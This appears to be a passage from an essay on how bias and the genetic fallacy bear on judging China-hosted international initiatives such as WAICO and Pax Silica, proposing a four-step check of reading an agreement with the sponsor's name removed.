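A debunking argument is an attempt to discredit a belief by showing that people would hold it whether or not it was true. For example, someone might argue that Americans' distrust of WAICO is worthless because they would distrust it however good it was.

The argument is half right. The experiments suggest that some suspicion of China would exist even without good grounds, which is a reason to give less weight to the fact that many Westerners are suspicious. But they don't show that the suspicion is unfounded. Inferring that would be another case of the genetic fallacy, and the evidence on how reliably governments keep their commitments would be just as strong if every critic of China were prejudiced.

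Research on bias also gives reason to doubt Chinese judgements of the West. An official in Beijing who sees every American chip rule as an attempt to keep China poor might well think so even if a particular rule were aimed narrowly at China's army. Chinese officials can't consistently cite this research to dismiss Western suspicion while exempting their own.

The two sides' biases can also differ in strength. Israelis rated Palestinians' hate 1.04 points above their love, while the gap was 0.68 points when Palestinians rated Israelis. So there is no reason to assume that American and Chinese biases cancel out.

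### Judging a proposal without its sponsor's name

A government deciding whether to join an initiative can reduce the effect of bias with a simple check:

1. Remove the sponsor's name from the text, along with the host city and any telltale slogans.
2. Ask officials who haven't followed the negotiations to assess the terms and write down their verdict.
3. Restore the name and let them revise the verdict, but only if they can state which fact about the sponsor changes it and which of the terms that fact affects.
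4. Ask whether the same fact would change the verdict if it were true of an ally.

An official who read WAICO's agreement in this way might accept its rules on voting and withdrawal but advise joining only if the Council agreed to cap donations. After learning that China was the host, she could also advise her government to ask that other countries' AI suppliers be listed on equal terms with Chinese ones. China's censorship at home would be a good reason to stay out of any training for internet regulators, but not out of a project on storm warnings. The fact that China is a dictatorship wouldn't be enough to change her advice unless she could explain which terms it made more dangerous.

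Judging an agreement with its sponsor's name removed works less well for experts, who would recognise the text anyway. The verdict also cannot be final, because the sponsor will help to run its organisation for years, and the sponsor's character may affect every decision.

Who sponsors an initiative should also matter more when its text is less detailed. Pax Silica's June statement is so brief that an official who read it without names could say very little about whether to join. The decision would depend almost entirely on who the sponsor was and how it had treated its partners. WAICO's agreement is more detailed, so a decision about joining should depend somewhat less on what people think of China.
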